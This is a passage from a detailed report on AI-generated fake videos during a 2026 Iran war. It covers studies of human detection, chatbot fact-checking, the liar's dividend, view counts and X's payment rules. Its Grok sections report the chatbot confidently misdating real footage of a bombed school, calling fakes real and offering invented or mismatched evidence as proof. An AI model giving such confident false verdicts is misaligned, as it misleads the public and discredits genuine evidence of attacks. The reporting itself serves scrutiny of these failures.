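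BOOM's check of three videos in early March shows the difference between visible errors and detector results as proof. Mahesh Jethmalani, a former member of India's upper house of parliament, posted a clip of supposed destruction in Bahrain. Two moving cars merge in it, and pedestrians appear and disappear, which readers can confirm by pausing the video. For another clip, of Israelis panicking during a missile attack, BOOM reported results from two detectors but no visible error, so readers had to trust the tools.

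Finding no artefact is weak evidence that a video is real, because people often mistake generated video for real footage. In the study by Liang and colleagues, twenty reviewers correctly identified generated clips in 60.3% of their judgments. The rate was 68.6% for open-source generators, 52.9% for commercial ones and 40.7% for Seedance 2.0. The reviewers also mistook real clips for generated ones in 22.8% of judgments. For 633 of the generated clips, five out of five reviewers accepted the clip as real.

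Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips to 212 students and 13 AI specialists. Overall accuracy was 54.7%, about the score from calling every clip fake. The specialists did slightly worse than the students, but their group was too small for the difference to mean much. Both studies used pictures without sound, and neither asked people to trace a source or look up a location, so they measured how well people judge by eye alone, without the other evidence a fact-checker can use.

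How well people recognise AI-generated clips also depends on the type of generator. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. Participants identified 79% of the clips animated from a still image as AI-generated, but only 43% of those made from a written prompt. They correctly identified real footage 64% of the time. The AI-generated clips came from three programs, including Google's Veo 3, so differences between the programs may explain part of the gap.

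People did better in an older test, *FakeParts* (2025), where 80 participants averaged 75.3% on real and partly faked clips and beat every detector tested. Better generators probably explain part of the drop in the 2026 figures, but the studies used different clips and different kinds of manipulation, so comparing them can't show how fast people are getting worse at spotting fakes. The gap between Seedance 2.0 and the open-source programs is better evidence of the generators' effect, because the same reviewers judged both.

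People who overestimate their ability to spot AI video may also spread more of the fakes. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney on everyday subjects such as health and entertainment, and found that this overconfidence was associated with a greater intention to share. That doesn't show that overconfidence causes people to share more.

Groups can be better than individuals at spotting fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined a Reddit forum where users discuss whether pictures and videos are real. The users' combined opinion was right for 72.3% of 285 posts. Of the 44 videos, they missed only three of the 21 AI-generated clips but called eight of the 23 real ones fake. Across all the posts, they called 55 real items AI-generated and missed 24 fakes.

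## Fakes declared real and real footage declared fake

Many X users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether war videos were real. A user tags Grok under a post and usually gets a public reply within seconds. On 28 February, the first day of the war, mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. On 5 March, Musk told users to "fact check and ask questions about any post" with Grok. By then, it had told people that real footage of a bombed Iranian school came from Pakistan.

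### Fake videos that Grok called real

BBC Verify saw many replies in which Grok said the AI-generated video of missiles striking Tel Aviv was real. Grok cited Newsweek and Reuters in support, according to the technology site TechBriefly, which did not identify the articles.

Wired reported that Grok gave the analyst Tal Hagin wrong places and dates when he asked it about another clip. Grok then gave him an AI-generated image as proof.

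Factnameh had collected further cases by late March. When asked in English about the soundless clip of missiles raining down on Israel, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes and gave a date for them. When asked in Arabic, it described the same scene as linked to Gaza and unrelated to Iran. It also gave inconsistent answers about an AI-generated video of people pledging loyalty to a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei, and misidentified the location of real footage of an Israeli strike on Gaza as Tehran. Pro-government Iranian accounts were sharing the Gaza footage as destruction in Israel.

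### How a chatbot reaches a verdict

A chatbot writes its reply word by word, choosing words that are likely to follow the text it was given. For Grok, that text can include the user's question, the post and search results. After an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv, the search results are full of true reports of missiles hitting the city. Those reports make "Yes, this is real" a likely reply, even if the clip is fake.

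Grok can process pictures, but readers can't tell from its reply how much the pictures affected the answer. A chatbot may not even receive them. When Full Fact tested several chatbots in 2026, OpenAI objected that some questions contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files.

Alex Mahadevan, who runs the Poynter Institute's media literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question. This could explain why the English and Arabic answers differed. He recommended narrow requests, such as asking a chatbot to read any visible text, instead of "Is this real?" Even narrow requests can fail. One AI-generated picture showed a missile with the words "In memory of Epstein Island victims", which somebody had added later. When users asked Grok to read the writing, it answered "Death to Israel".

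RTÉ asked Grok how it checks videos. According to the reply, Grok uses patterns from its training data, looks for artefacts and searches posts on X. This is poor evidence of how Grok works, because a chatbot generates a description of itself in the same way as any other answer. Observing how its verdicts change when the text around a video changes gives better evidence.

### The airport video of June 2025

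*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes an AI-generated video from the twelve-day war that passed 6.8 million views on X. It showed a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion. The man who posted it said it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. Grok contradicted him, but users kept asking. They tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 replies.

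The replies sometimes changed from yes to no within a minute. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, or 34% including those that placed the damage at a different airport. Some replies cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

The earliest screenshot showing the note is from 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It then used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic. The video had not changed, so Grok's answers improved because of text a human had written. Some later replies still called the footage real.

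DFRLab also found that Grok cited accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN as evidence that an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv was real. It did better with a written rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it could not verify the claim.

### Later tests and X's silence

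Grok did better in a later comparison, described in *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Renault and colleagues gave 188 posts to three professional fact-checkers, and Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). But this is little evidence of how well Grok judges war videos. Of the answered requests to Grok in Wack and Warren's own sample, about 90% were about whether a claim was true, and only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic.

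Full Fact's test included more pictures. Starting in February 2026, it asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini about claims it was checking, shortly before publishing its articles. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months but did not give the number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Grok and a Gemini model called a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral real, and ChatGPT mistook video game footage of a fighter plane being shot down for film of Israel's missile defences.

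Chatbots from all three companies misidentified a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station on 8 March. An X user had captioned it as firefighting in Tel Aviv. Grok first accepted the caption, then said the video showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. ChatGPT and a Gemini model dated it to October 2024, and ChatGPT named a street in Tel Aviv. The chatbots may have been repeating the same mistaken text, but nobody has traced it. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok also told users a real photograph of the fire was AI-generated.

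After publishing its articles, Full Fact asked the chatbots the same questions again, and they often gave corrected answers that cited those articles. This helps people who ask later, but a war video can get most of its views before any article exists. Some errors also remained, and Grok still described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

Google said Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims when Google retested them. But by then, the chatbot may have had access to Full Fact's articles. X did not respond to Full Fact, RTÉ or BBC Verify.

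The closest thing to a public response from X was an exchange between Nikita Bier, its head of product, and Grok. A real video taken after Israeli strikes on Tehran showed fire running along drainage channels beside a boulevard. Grok attributed it to the 2017 Skirball Fire in Los Angeles, and repeated this after users supplied footage of that fire for comparison. Bier told it to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note". Grok's next reply acknowledged the strikes, citing news reports that Tehran's oil depots had been hit, but still placed the video in California and said someone had edited in the Persian signs.

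### The bombed school in Minab

Grok's errors about the school in Minab affected evidence of a deadly attack. On 28 February, an X user asked it for the precise time and place of a video showing crowds around the damaged building. Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, recorded three incompatible answers for the Indian site BOOM:

- Grok first said the video showed the aftermath of the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014.
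- It told other users that the video showed an attack by the Islamic State group on a girls' school in Kabul in May 2021.
- Later it correctly told some users that the video came from Minab and was new.

When a user asked Grok for proof that the video was from Peshawar, Grok linked to an NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video. The user objected, and Grok replied that the crowds, smoke and a silver car "all match exactly". Journalist Nilo Tabrizy matched the building to a location in Minab. DW also confirmed that the footage was authentic and found that video from Peshawar looked entirely different.

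The Spanish news agency EFE had posted its own video of the bombing, which Grok called an old clip from Kabul. The agency's staff committee complained. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reported that Grok's later correction did not go viral while the wrong verdict kept circulating, but it gave no figures. Users also relied on Grok when they accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake image of the school. According to the EBU, RTVE's fact-checkers found that Grok repeated the error for hours and called the media reports a hoax.

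Chatbots also misidentified a photograph of freshly dug graves for the victims. Grok placed it in Jakarta in one answer and gave Factnameh's researchers a different explanation in another. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini misidentified the picture too, and that the two chatbots variously described it as a disaster scene from Turkey or Indonesia. Most of these answers about Minab gave real pictures a false place and date rather than calling them AI-generated, and that was enough to make a real attack look like a hoax.

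### The New York Times crowd photograph

People also dismissed real pictures as fake without relying on a chatbot. On 9 March, The New York Times published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square celebrating Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the picture showed signs of digital manipulation, citing uniform noise across the crowd, unusually clean areas around a fountain, and flags spaced so evenly that they might have been copied and pasted. Conservative accounts spread the accusation, and some said the photograph was from 2020, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*.

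The newspaper replied that the analysis had used a reposted copy and mistaken ordinary compression for manipulation. This kind of analysis requires the original file. PolitiFact also found the image authentic. The claim that the photograph dated from 2020 contradicted the claim that AI had made it, though both suited people who did not want to believe in the crowd.

People had some reason to suspect news photographs that month. On 19 March, DW reported that AI-generated pictures from an agency called SalamPix had fooled international news outlets, including DW. Those pictures are a reason to check where a photograph came from, but they aren't evidence that a photograph is fake when its photographer is named and the photographer's newspaper vouches for it.

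### The videos of a living prime minister

False reports of Netanyahu's death were circulating when he gave a video press briefing on 12 March. In a low-resolution frame, his right hand seemed to have six fingers, and users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he must be dead. PolitiFact watched the full briefing and found that his hands looked normal throughout. The side of his palm had probably looked like an extra finger because of the light on it.

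Grok repeated the users' mistake on 13 March, replying that the hand "clearly shows six fingers" and calling this a classic AI artefact (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, BOOM).

Two days later Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café in Jerusalem, where he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Grok called this a deepfake too. In a reply reproduced by NDTV, it cited as evidence that "the original post explicitly calls it advanced unreleased AI". It had apparently treated a caption on X as a fact about how the video was made. In another reply, reproduced in The Free Press Journal's *Looks like AI*, Grok argued that a casual coffee-shop video with no visible security did not match how Netanyahu usually appears in public. But Netanyahu had an obvious reason to behave unusually, because he was trying to disprove his own death.

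Users found their own supposed errors, including coffee that didn't spill, a pocket that seemed to jump, and a till that they said showed the year 2024. Several checks supported the video:

- The café published its own photographs of the visit.
- The beams and shelves matched a video of the interior from September 2025, as Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, showed.
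- Researchers at Northwestern University read the year on the till as 2026, although their analysis of the videos gave mixed results overall.
- GetReal Security, a company that detects deepfakes, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound.
- Three expert teams working with the human rights group WITNESS found no significant evidence of manipulation. They attributed odd pixels around the cup to its contrast with Netanyahu's jacket, and the blurred background to a phone's portrait mode.

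The photographs and the matching interior are the most useful of these checks because they don't depend on a detector, and one detector, Hive, had wrongly given this video a high AI score.

On 16 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself meeting people outdoors. His ring seemed to vanish in some frames, probably because of compression or dropped frames, and a Community Note labelled the footage fake. The next day he appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said Trump had asked him to make sure Netanyahu was all right.

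Tuquero reported 218,580 appearances of "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That count includes jokes and possibly denials, so it doesn't measure how many people believed the claim. The doubters also had one real precedent, since Netanyahu's official account had earlier posted the video in which an AI-generated voice made him speak Farsi.

### Alimardani and Rigot's argument

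In July 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) argued that the damage from fakes extends well beyond the people they deceive. The article, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how AI lets every side in a war dismiss evidence it dislikes. Mahsa Alimardani works for WITNESS, and Afsaneh Rigot founded The De|Center, a digital rights group.

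The "liar's dividend", a term from 2018, is the benefit that wrongdoers gain when people know that convincing fakes exist. Someone caught on film can claim that the film is fake. Iran's government has a long record of dismissing evidence of its own violence. After the Minab attack, its foreign minister posted the photograph of the graves, and some opposition accounts outside Iran called it AI-generated.

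Alimardani and Rigot also argue that a fake can discredit the true claim it was meant to support. Iranian security forces had killed protesters in January 2026, and checkpoint guards detained people who had protest footage on their phones. Some witnesses in Shiraz photographed only the blood on the pavement because raising their phones higher was too dangerous. In April the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked Tehran streets as an image of those killings. Fact-checkers debunked the picture, and Alimardani and Rigot say it gave the Iranian government a way to cast doubt on the real evidence.

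They argue that a fake or a false accusation can succeed even if someone disproves it quickly, because it only has to create "an interval of doubt". They therefore want people who record abuses to be better protected, and cameras and platforms to preserve a record of where a file came from. A signed record made at the moment of filming would have been useful for the Minab video, but it would have put witnesses at risk if it identified them.

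### What the evidence shows about doubt

People falsely claimed that genuine footage of the graves, the Tehran crowd and Netanyahu's café visit was AI-generated. In the RTVE case, users repeated Grok's error as a reason to reject a real picture. It is much harder to show that the fake videos caused this, since people might have doubted the same pictures without them.

The false accusations that Factnameh saw in June 2025 began before AI-generated videos of that war appeared, which is evidence against the simple explanation that AI fakes lead people to dismiss real footage. AI fakes of earlier events could still have influenced users, but the claim that the Minab video came from Peshawar did not depend on AI. Alimardani and Rigot themselves attribute many Iranians' disbelief about civilian deaths in 2025 to decades of lies by their government.

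A study of Sudan also points to causes of distrust that predate AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined reactions to Mubarak Ardol, a politician who in July 2023 falsely claimed that an authentic recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 popular comments under his post, 91.4% expressed distrust and only two accepted his claim. Many commenters cited his reputation, or thought that AI could not have imitated the inside jokes and overlapping voices. When people distrusted a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, their reasons mostly concerned the source and the politics, and only about a tenth concerned AI. The samples are small, and the argument that AI couldn't do something is much weaker in 2026, but the Ardol case still shows that calling evidence fake doesn't always work.

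Counts from X are larger but harder to interpret. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* found more than 5,000 Community Notes mentioning AI since the war began, the highest level since generative tools became widely available. A note mentioning AI may be right or wrong, and Brookings called it only "likely" that some reflected the liar's dividend. The broad search terms also included "bot" and "palm", the name of an older Google model, and "palm" could match notes about Netanyahu's hand or Dubai's Palm Jumeirah.

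Wack and Warren came closer to measuring doubt about true posts. They collected 47,899 requests for Grok to check posts from January and February 2026. Of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. However, users who asked for a check didn't necessarily disbelieve the post, and the verdicts were Grok's own. The sample also ended on the first day of the war, so it can't show whether the March fakes increased people's doubts.

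Survey experiments offer some causal evidence about the effects of warnings, but not of fakes themselves. Wack and Warren cite research in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news about misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made true information seem less credible. Alimardani and Rigot's article doesn't report an experiment that directly tests their argument, which would require showing AI-generated war videos to one group and none to another, then asking both about the same genuine footage.

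X's rules make doubt about real footage harder to correct. Community Notes contributors can write notes saying that a post is accurate, and they wrote 2,981 of these on the posts in Wack and Warren's data, but X does not display them. X therefore could not show a note simply confirming that the Minab video was real, although it could show one wrongly calling Netanyahu's outdoor video fake.

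## How far the videos spread, who posted them and who profited

The AI-generated video with the largest reported audience shows the Burj Khalifa burning. BBC Verify reported on 6 March that the video had drawn tens of millions of views, apparently across all the copies it had found. Most other counts cover a single post on X, so they understate the total views of widely copied clips.

An X account called News Now posted an AI-generated video of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv that got more than 11 million views, the highest count for a single post. This count comes from *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. Cyabra, a company that sells analysis of online campaigns, reports other high counts in *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), which covers the first week of the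 war, and *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026), which adds findings up to 23 March.

Some of the most viewed clips came later. The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Dubai plane crash near Tel Aviv’s airport is AI-generated* covers an April clip of an airliner that had supposedly crashed with Israeli soldiers on board. Its *Viral video of Iranian soldiers launching rocket at US military helicopter* (2026) covers the fake Apache shootdown in June.

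| Clip | Reported views | When posted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burj Khalifa in flames | tens of millions | from 2 March | apparently all known copies |
| Missile attack on Tel Aviv, from News Now | over 11 million | 28 February to 27 March | one X post |
| Carrier clip marked "96_W6" | 8 million by midday on 2 March | 1 March | one X post |
| Iranian superweapon, from @iranwar49 | 7 million | early March | one TikTok post |
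| American military funeral procession | 6.5 million | by 23 March | one video, platform not given |
| Airliner crash near Tel Aviv | 6.2 million | April | one X post |
| Apache hit by a shoulder-fired missile | 4.9 million, later over 5 million | 10 June | one X post |
| American servicewoman crying | 4.4 million | early April | one X post |
| American strike on the Shahid Bagheri | almost 4 million | 28 May | one X post |
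| Tel Aviv skyline | about 3.8 million | 3 March | one X post |
| B-52 destroyed | over 3 million | July | views on X |
| Weeping Israeli soldiers | over 1.6 million | March | views on X |

Small differences in this ranking mean little, because fact-checkers recorded the view counts at different times. The carrier video's count dates from about a day after the post appeared, and nobody has published a later one. The March clips of a B-2 on a truck and a wrecked F-35 are not ranked because no fact-checker recorded their views.

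The News Now video may be the Tel Aviv skyline clip, but ISD did not describe it in enough detail to tell. If they are the same, the skyline clip had about 15 million views across the posts with known counts and would rank above the carrier clip.

Reports also differ on how many views the Tel Aviv video received. TechBriefly's *BBC Verify* (2026), a summary of the BBC's investigation, gives "tens of millions" of views for the video of missiles striking the city. The BBC's own text gives that figure for the Burj Khalifa clip, and gives only a count of posts and shares for the Tel Aviv video. TechBriefly probably attached the number to the wrong clip. The Tel Aviv video may still have reached tens of millions of views across all its copies, but the BBC did not report that.

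Where fact-checkers also counted views of the copies, a single post had nearly all the views. The airliner post had 6.2 million, a second account's copy had 40,000, and a group of other posts had 48,000 combined. Views of the skyline clip were similarly concentrated among the posts with known counts. A few large accounts therefore contributed much more to the reach of these clips on X than the many small accounts that copied them.

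IBTimes UK reports 70 million views for the video game clip of an American jet under attack, more than any count reported for an AI-generated video. It is unclear whether the 70 million views are for one post or many.

### Counts for the war as a whole

The New York Times article *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson and Cardia, 2026) identified more than 110 unique AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks of the war. Copies don't inflate this total because each fake is counted once. But the total combines images with videos, and it is a minimum because it includes only the fakes the reporters found.

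The EBU reported that by 4 March Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have set a record for the number of AI-generated videos and images to go viral during a conflict. His claim was about the number of fakes rather than their views. The three most viewed fakes of the June 2025 war had together passed 100 million views, and no published figures show that the top three of 2026 drew more.

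Brookings (2026) found that the share of Community Notes on X mentioning AI rose from 1.5% around the 2024 American election to between 7% and 8% in the two months before its analysis. The rise began before the war, with notes about a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and immigration raids in Minnesota.

ISD's total of more than a billion views is the largest of the wider counts and the easiest to misread. ISD's analysts found a few suspicious accounts in X's "For You" feed, where an algorithm selects posts for each user. They recorded when each account changed its name, where it seemed to be based and when it bought a blue tick, and mapped which accounts reposted one another. This led them to two networks, which they named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War.

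| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | 23 | 18 |
| Views, 28 February to 27 March | over 772 million | over 370 million |
| Reposts that came from inside the network | 82% | 91% |
| Apparent location of most accounts | West Asia | South and Southeast Asia |

The billion views cover everything the accounts posted. The most viewed BRICS4CLICKS post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and the most viewed Verified4War post repeated the rumour that Netanyahu was dead. The News Now video received about 1% of the billion views. ISD says other AI-generated posts received millions of views but gives no total.

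The distinction is already missing from ISD's *Iran war highlights dangers of AI-generated media* (2026), a short notice about press coverage of the research. The notice describes two dozen accounts that circulated AI-generated content, then says that "these posts" gained more than a billion views. A reader would naturally conclude that people had watched AI fakes a billion times.

ISD's method also favours successful accounts, because the analysts started with posts that X was already recommending. They suspected that the networks had artificially inflated their popularity, so some of the billion views may not have come from people.

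Cyabra counted more than 145 million views for over 37,000 posts, videos and other items on X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok between 28 February and 7 March. Cyabra describes these items in one place as AI-generated or manipulated and in another as content that promoted Iran's narrative. The second description could include ordinary posts supporting Iran, so the 145 million figure is not a reliable count of views of AI-generated videos.

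According to Cyabra, TikTok supplied 72% of the views and X only 9.8%, or about 14 million. Fourteen million is implausibly low for all pro-Iranian fakes on X, because the 96_W6 carrier post and the best-known skyline post together had nearly 12 million views, and the two networks ISD studied averaged about 40 million a day over the month. Cyabra must have collected only a small part of the relevant posts on X. Its figures show that some fakes did very well on TikTok, but they are poor evidence of how the platforms compare.

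NewsGuard, which rates news sites and tracks false claims, had listed 169 false claims about the war by 13 November, with hundreds of millions of views in total (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, 2026). *Disinformation on US Iran war takes* (2026) reports an early NewsGuard count of at least 21.9 million views on X. The 169 claims are of every kind, not only fake videos, and include the false claim that Netanyahu's genuine café video was AI-generated.

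### Who made the clips and who spread them

On 16 March, Donald Trump described Iran as a country "based on disinformation" that was now using "disinformation plus AI". According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, he also accused Western media of "close coordination" with Tehran, without giving evidence. Iranian officials and state media did spread fakes, but that doesn't mean they made the famous clips or directed the people who posted them.

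The known origins of the most-viewed clips do not suggest that the Iranian government made them. The skyline video came from pages that labelled it as entertainment, the earliest known post of the burning Burj Khalifa was a parodist's joke, and the carrier clip from August 2025 was an experiment by someone who makes advertisements. The makers of the 96_W6 clip and the video of the weeping Israeli soldiers are unknown, so an Iranian agency could have made either, but nobody has published evidence that one did.

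@MojtabaSpoof, the parody account that posted the burning tower, may have been part of the Verified4War network, whose accounts worked together to attract attention to war posts. ISD lists an account named "Mojtaba Khamenei Parody" in the network but did not publish its handle, so the two may be different accounts. ISD thinks the network used such names to avoid removal under X's rules on impersonation.

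Many of the people who spread the clips seem to have wanted money or followers. X's Nikita Bier said the company had found a man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos. According to Tress, Bier said the accounts had changed their names to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the war began, though a time difference could explain the early date. X had also removed "IDF Girl" accounts, named after the Israeli army, that were run from Pakistan. Commercial motives would explain why operators in one country ran accounts that appealed to opposite sides.

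Bier said that "99%" of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to "game monetization", but he published no data to support the figure. He also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since X can cut off payments but can't do much about a foreign government's motives. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Tuquero that he had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spread false claims about the war, and that some of them appeared to earn money from it.

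Most of the fakes made Iran look stronger or its enemies weaker, but this does not show who paid for them, because anyone seeking views had good reason to post dramatic Iranian successes, which were popular. Some profitable fakes favoured the other side. The clip in MEAWW's *video showing a deadly US attack on an Iranian drone carrier* (2026), which had almost four million views, appeared to show an American victory.

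### Evidence of Iranian direction

The clearest examples of state involvement are posts by official or state-controlled accounts. The Tehran Times shared the fake satellite picture of a damaged American base, and Iran's embassy in Austria posted the AI-generated picture of a schoolbag. Both were still pictures, not videos. Nobody has shown that the Iranian state made or commissioned any of the five best-known kinds of video from March.

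Iranian diplomats also boosted accounts that posted such videos. ISD found that Iran's embassies in South Africa and Australia had shared BRICS4CLICKS content, as had Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna. These reposts do not show that either government runs the accounts, and ISD found no further evidence that one does. ISD could not tell whether the networks wanted money or political influence.

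Cyabra reached a much firmer conclusion, calling the activity a coordinated Iranian campaign. It considered the activity coordinated because many accounts used the same videos, captions and hashtags, and because large numbers of posts appeared together. On 5 March, for example, 1,053 posts came out at 07:00 UTC and another 1,191 at 11:00. It attributed the campaign to Iran because the hashtag #israelterroriststate and the message of Iranian dominance had also appeared in earlier campaigns that it had linked to Iran.

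This is fairly good evidence that some accounts coordinated, but weak evidence of an Iranian origin. Anyone who sympathises with Iran can use a hashtag, and people who want views copy whatever works. The most prominent account in one part of the report claimed to be in Los Angeles, but Cyabra placed it in Iran without explaining how. Its captions appeared to contain the original prompts, which helps prove the videos were AI-generated. However, a disciplined intelligence service would probably have deleted the prompts.

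Cyabra concluded that the campaign "did not spread organically", even though by its own figures fake accounts made up only about an eighth of the potential reach. It classified 19% of the accounts as inauthentic and attributed 18 million potential views to their content.

Other reports seem to have repeated Cyabra's finding rather than reached it independently. Brookings mentions a recent report that traced a deepfake campaign to the Iranian regime through identical captions, synchronised posting and hashtag clusters, which closely matches Cyabra's argument. The Decoder cites Cyabra by name for the claim that most of the AI fakes served Iranian propaganda.

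Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* describes TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated videos of Iranian women as fighter pilots and gained more than 25 million views within days. The accounts were created in batches and used identical captions. This is good evidence that one operator ran many of them, but that operator could have been commercial.

There is better evidence that a state directed a different network. Researchers at Clemson University linked about 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky to the Revolutionary Guards, Tuquero reported. Their operators posed as people such as Latina women in Texas or residents of the British Isles, posted about immigration or Scottish independence, and switched to pro-Iranian messages after 28 February. In describing the research, Tuquero did not connect the accounts to any of the best-known videos.

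Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told Tuquero that Iran's covert propaganda was "rarely wholly invented" and usually consisted of biased material that appeared under a false name. This fits NewsGuard's tracker, in which Marchl and colleagues found that the false claims were overwhelmingly pro-Iranian but that only a handful had originated with Iranian state media. They suggest that bombing may have reduced the state's capacity to produce such claims, and note that Iran already produced less disinformation than Russia or China.

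The tracker can't rule out secret government direction, since a government can pay people who appear independent. Alimardani told Tuquero that accounts using AI to spread the regime's story could belong to sympathisers or to contractors. The United States is now less able to find out, because Trump's second administration closed the FBI task force and the State Department centre that had monitored foreign influence campaigns.

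### How X's payments worked

To join X's revenue-sharing scheme in March 2026, a user needed a Premium subscription and five million organic impressions (unpaid displays of their posts) within three months, the digital media expert Timothy Graham told BBC Verify. X based payments on engagement, so a false video could then earn as much as a true one with the same audience.

X does not publish its payment rates, but Graham estimated that it paid about 8 to 12 dollars per million impressions from verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers.

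At that rate, if every view had come from a verified user, the carrier post with 8 million views would have earned $64 to $96. The two networks that ISD studied would have earned roughly $9,000 to $14,000 in the month, or a few hundred dollars for each of the 41 accounts. Actual earnings would have been lower, and these figures are only illustrations because it is not known which of the accounts X paid.

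Graham's estimate suggests that one successful clip earned very little, although he called viral AI-generated content "basically a money printer". The business makes more sense for someone who runs many accounts and spends almost nothing on each video. Victoire Rio, who directs the technology policy group What To Fix, told BBC Verify that generating videos and posting them to social media could now be almost fully automated. A few hundred dollars a month is also worth more in some countries than in others.

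X earned money from these accounts too. Nearly two-thirds of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts had bought a Premium subscription since February, and every account in Verified4War had one. In February, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported that X appeared to be profiting from more than two dozen premium accounts of Iranian officials and state-controlled media, possibly in breach of US sanctions. X then removed the blue ticks from some of those accounts.

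### The rule of 3 March

Bier announced on 3 March that X would suspend users from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were made with AI. Users who did so again would be permanently excluded from revenue sharing. X would identify violations through Community Notes or through metadata and other signals from AI tools, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) reports.

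This was X's first rule requiring users to disclose AI content of any kind, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). It was also very narrow:

- It did not affect accounts outside the payment scheme.
- It covered videos but not still pictures such as the fake satellite image.
- It did not mention game footage or old film with a false caption.
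- X could leave an unlabelled video online and continue to recommend it.
- A user who added a label could still earn money from the video.

A label may do little to limit a clip's audience. The News Now video of Tel Aviv had one and still passed 11 million views, though ISD did not say when the label appeared.

Little is known about how X has enforced the rule. X did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts had lost payments, according to *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*. Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP in mid-March that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI war content. He pointed to a paying account whose AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel had drawn more views than Bier's announcement of the rule. Bier had also asked the paying account that posted the Burj Khalifa video to label it, but the account did not.

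On 2 April, a month after the announcement, an X account that frequently shares AI-generated content posted the fake video of an explosion at Mossad's headquarters. The post gained more than two million views, The Express Tribune reported. X's rule failed to stop popular AI fakes from spreading, but that doesn't prove X ignored it. The penalty was a loss of money, not removal, and outsiders can't see whom X pays.

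X removed many of the accounts in the two networks, including Times of Iran News, which had changed its name 69 times and supplied about 40% of Verified4War's views. ISD could not establish whether X knew that the accounts belonged to networks or had removed them for other reasons.

Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety programme at Cornell Tech, called the policy reasonable but doubted that X could catch most of the accounts that posted unlabelled AI videos without wrongly punishing many others. Metadata is easy to remove and published notes are rare, so X would probably miss many offenders if it relied on them.

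X later replaced the whole payment scheme. It closed revenue sharing to new members on 7 August, and existing members stopped earning on 7 September. According to *New rules revealed* (Pavithran, 2026), Allegra Jacchia, X's head of creators, said the incentives had become "misaligned" because some users were reusing other people's work; fake war videos were not the stated reason.

X's *Original Content Rewards Program* (2026) describes the replacement, which keeps the 90-day penalty and permanent exclusion. It also denies payment for videos copied from other users or platforms, for misleading content and for any post with a Community Note that raters have found helpful. Under these rules, most accounts that copied the skyline clip should have earned nothing from it. Someone who makes and labels an AI war video may still qualify if X does not consider it misleading. X has published no figures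 on how it applies the new rules.

### Meta and TikTok

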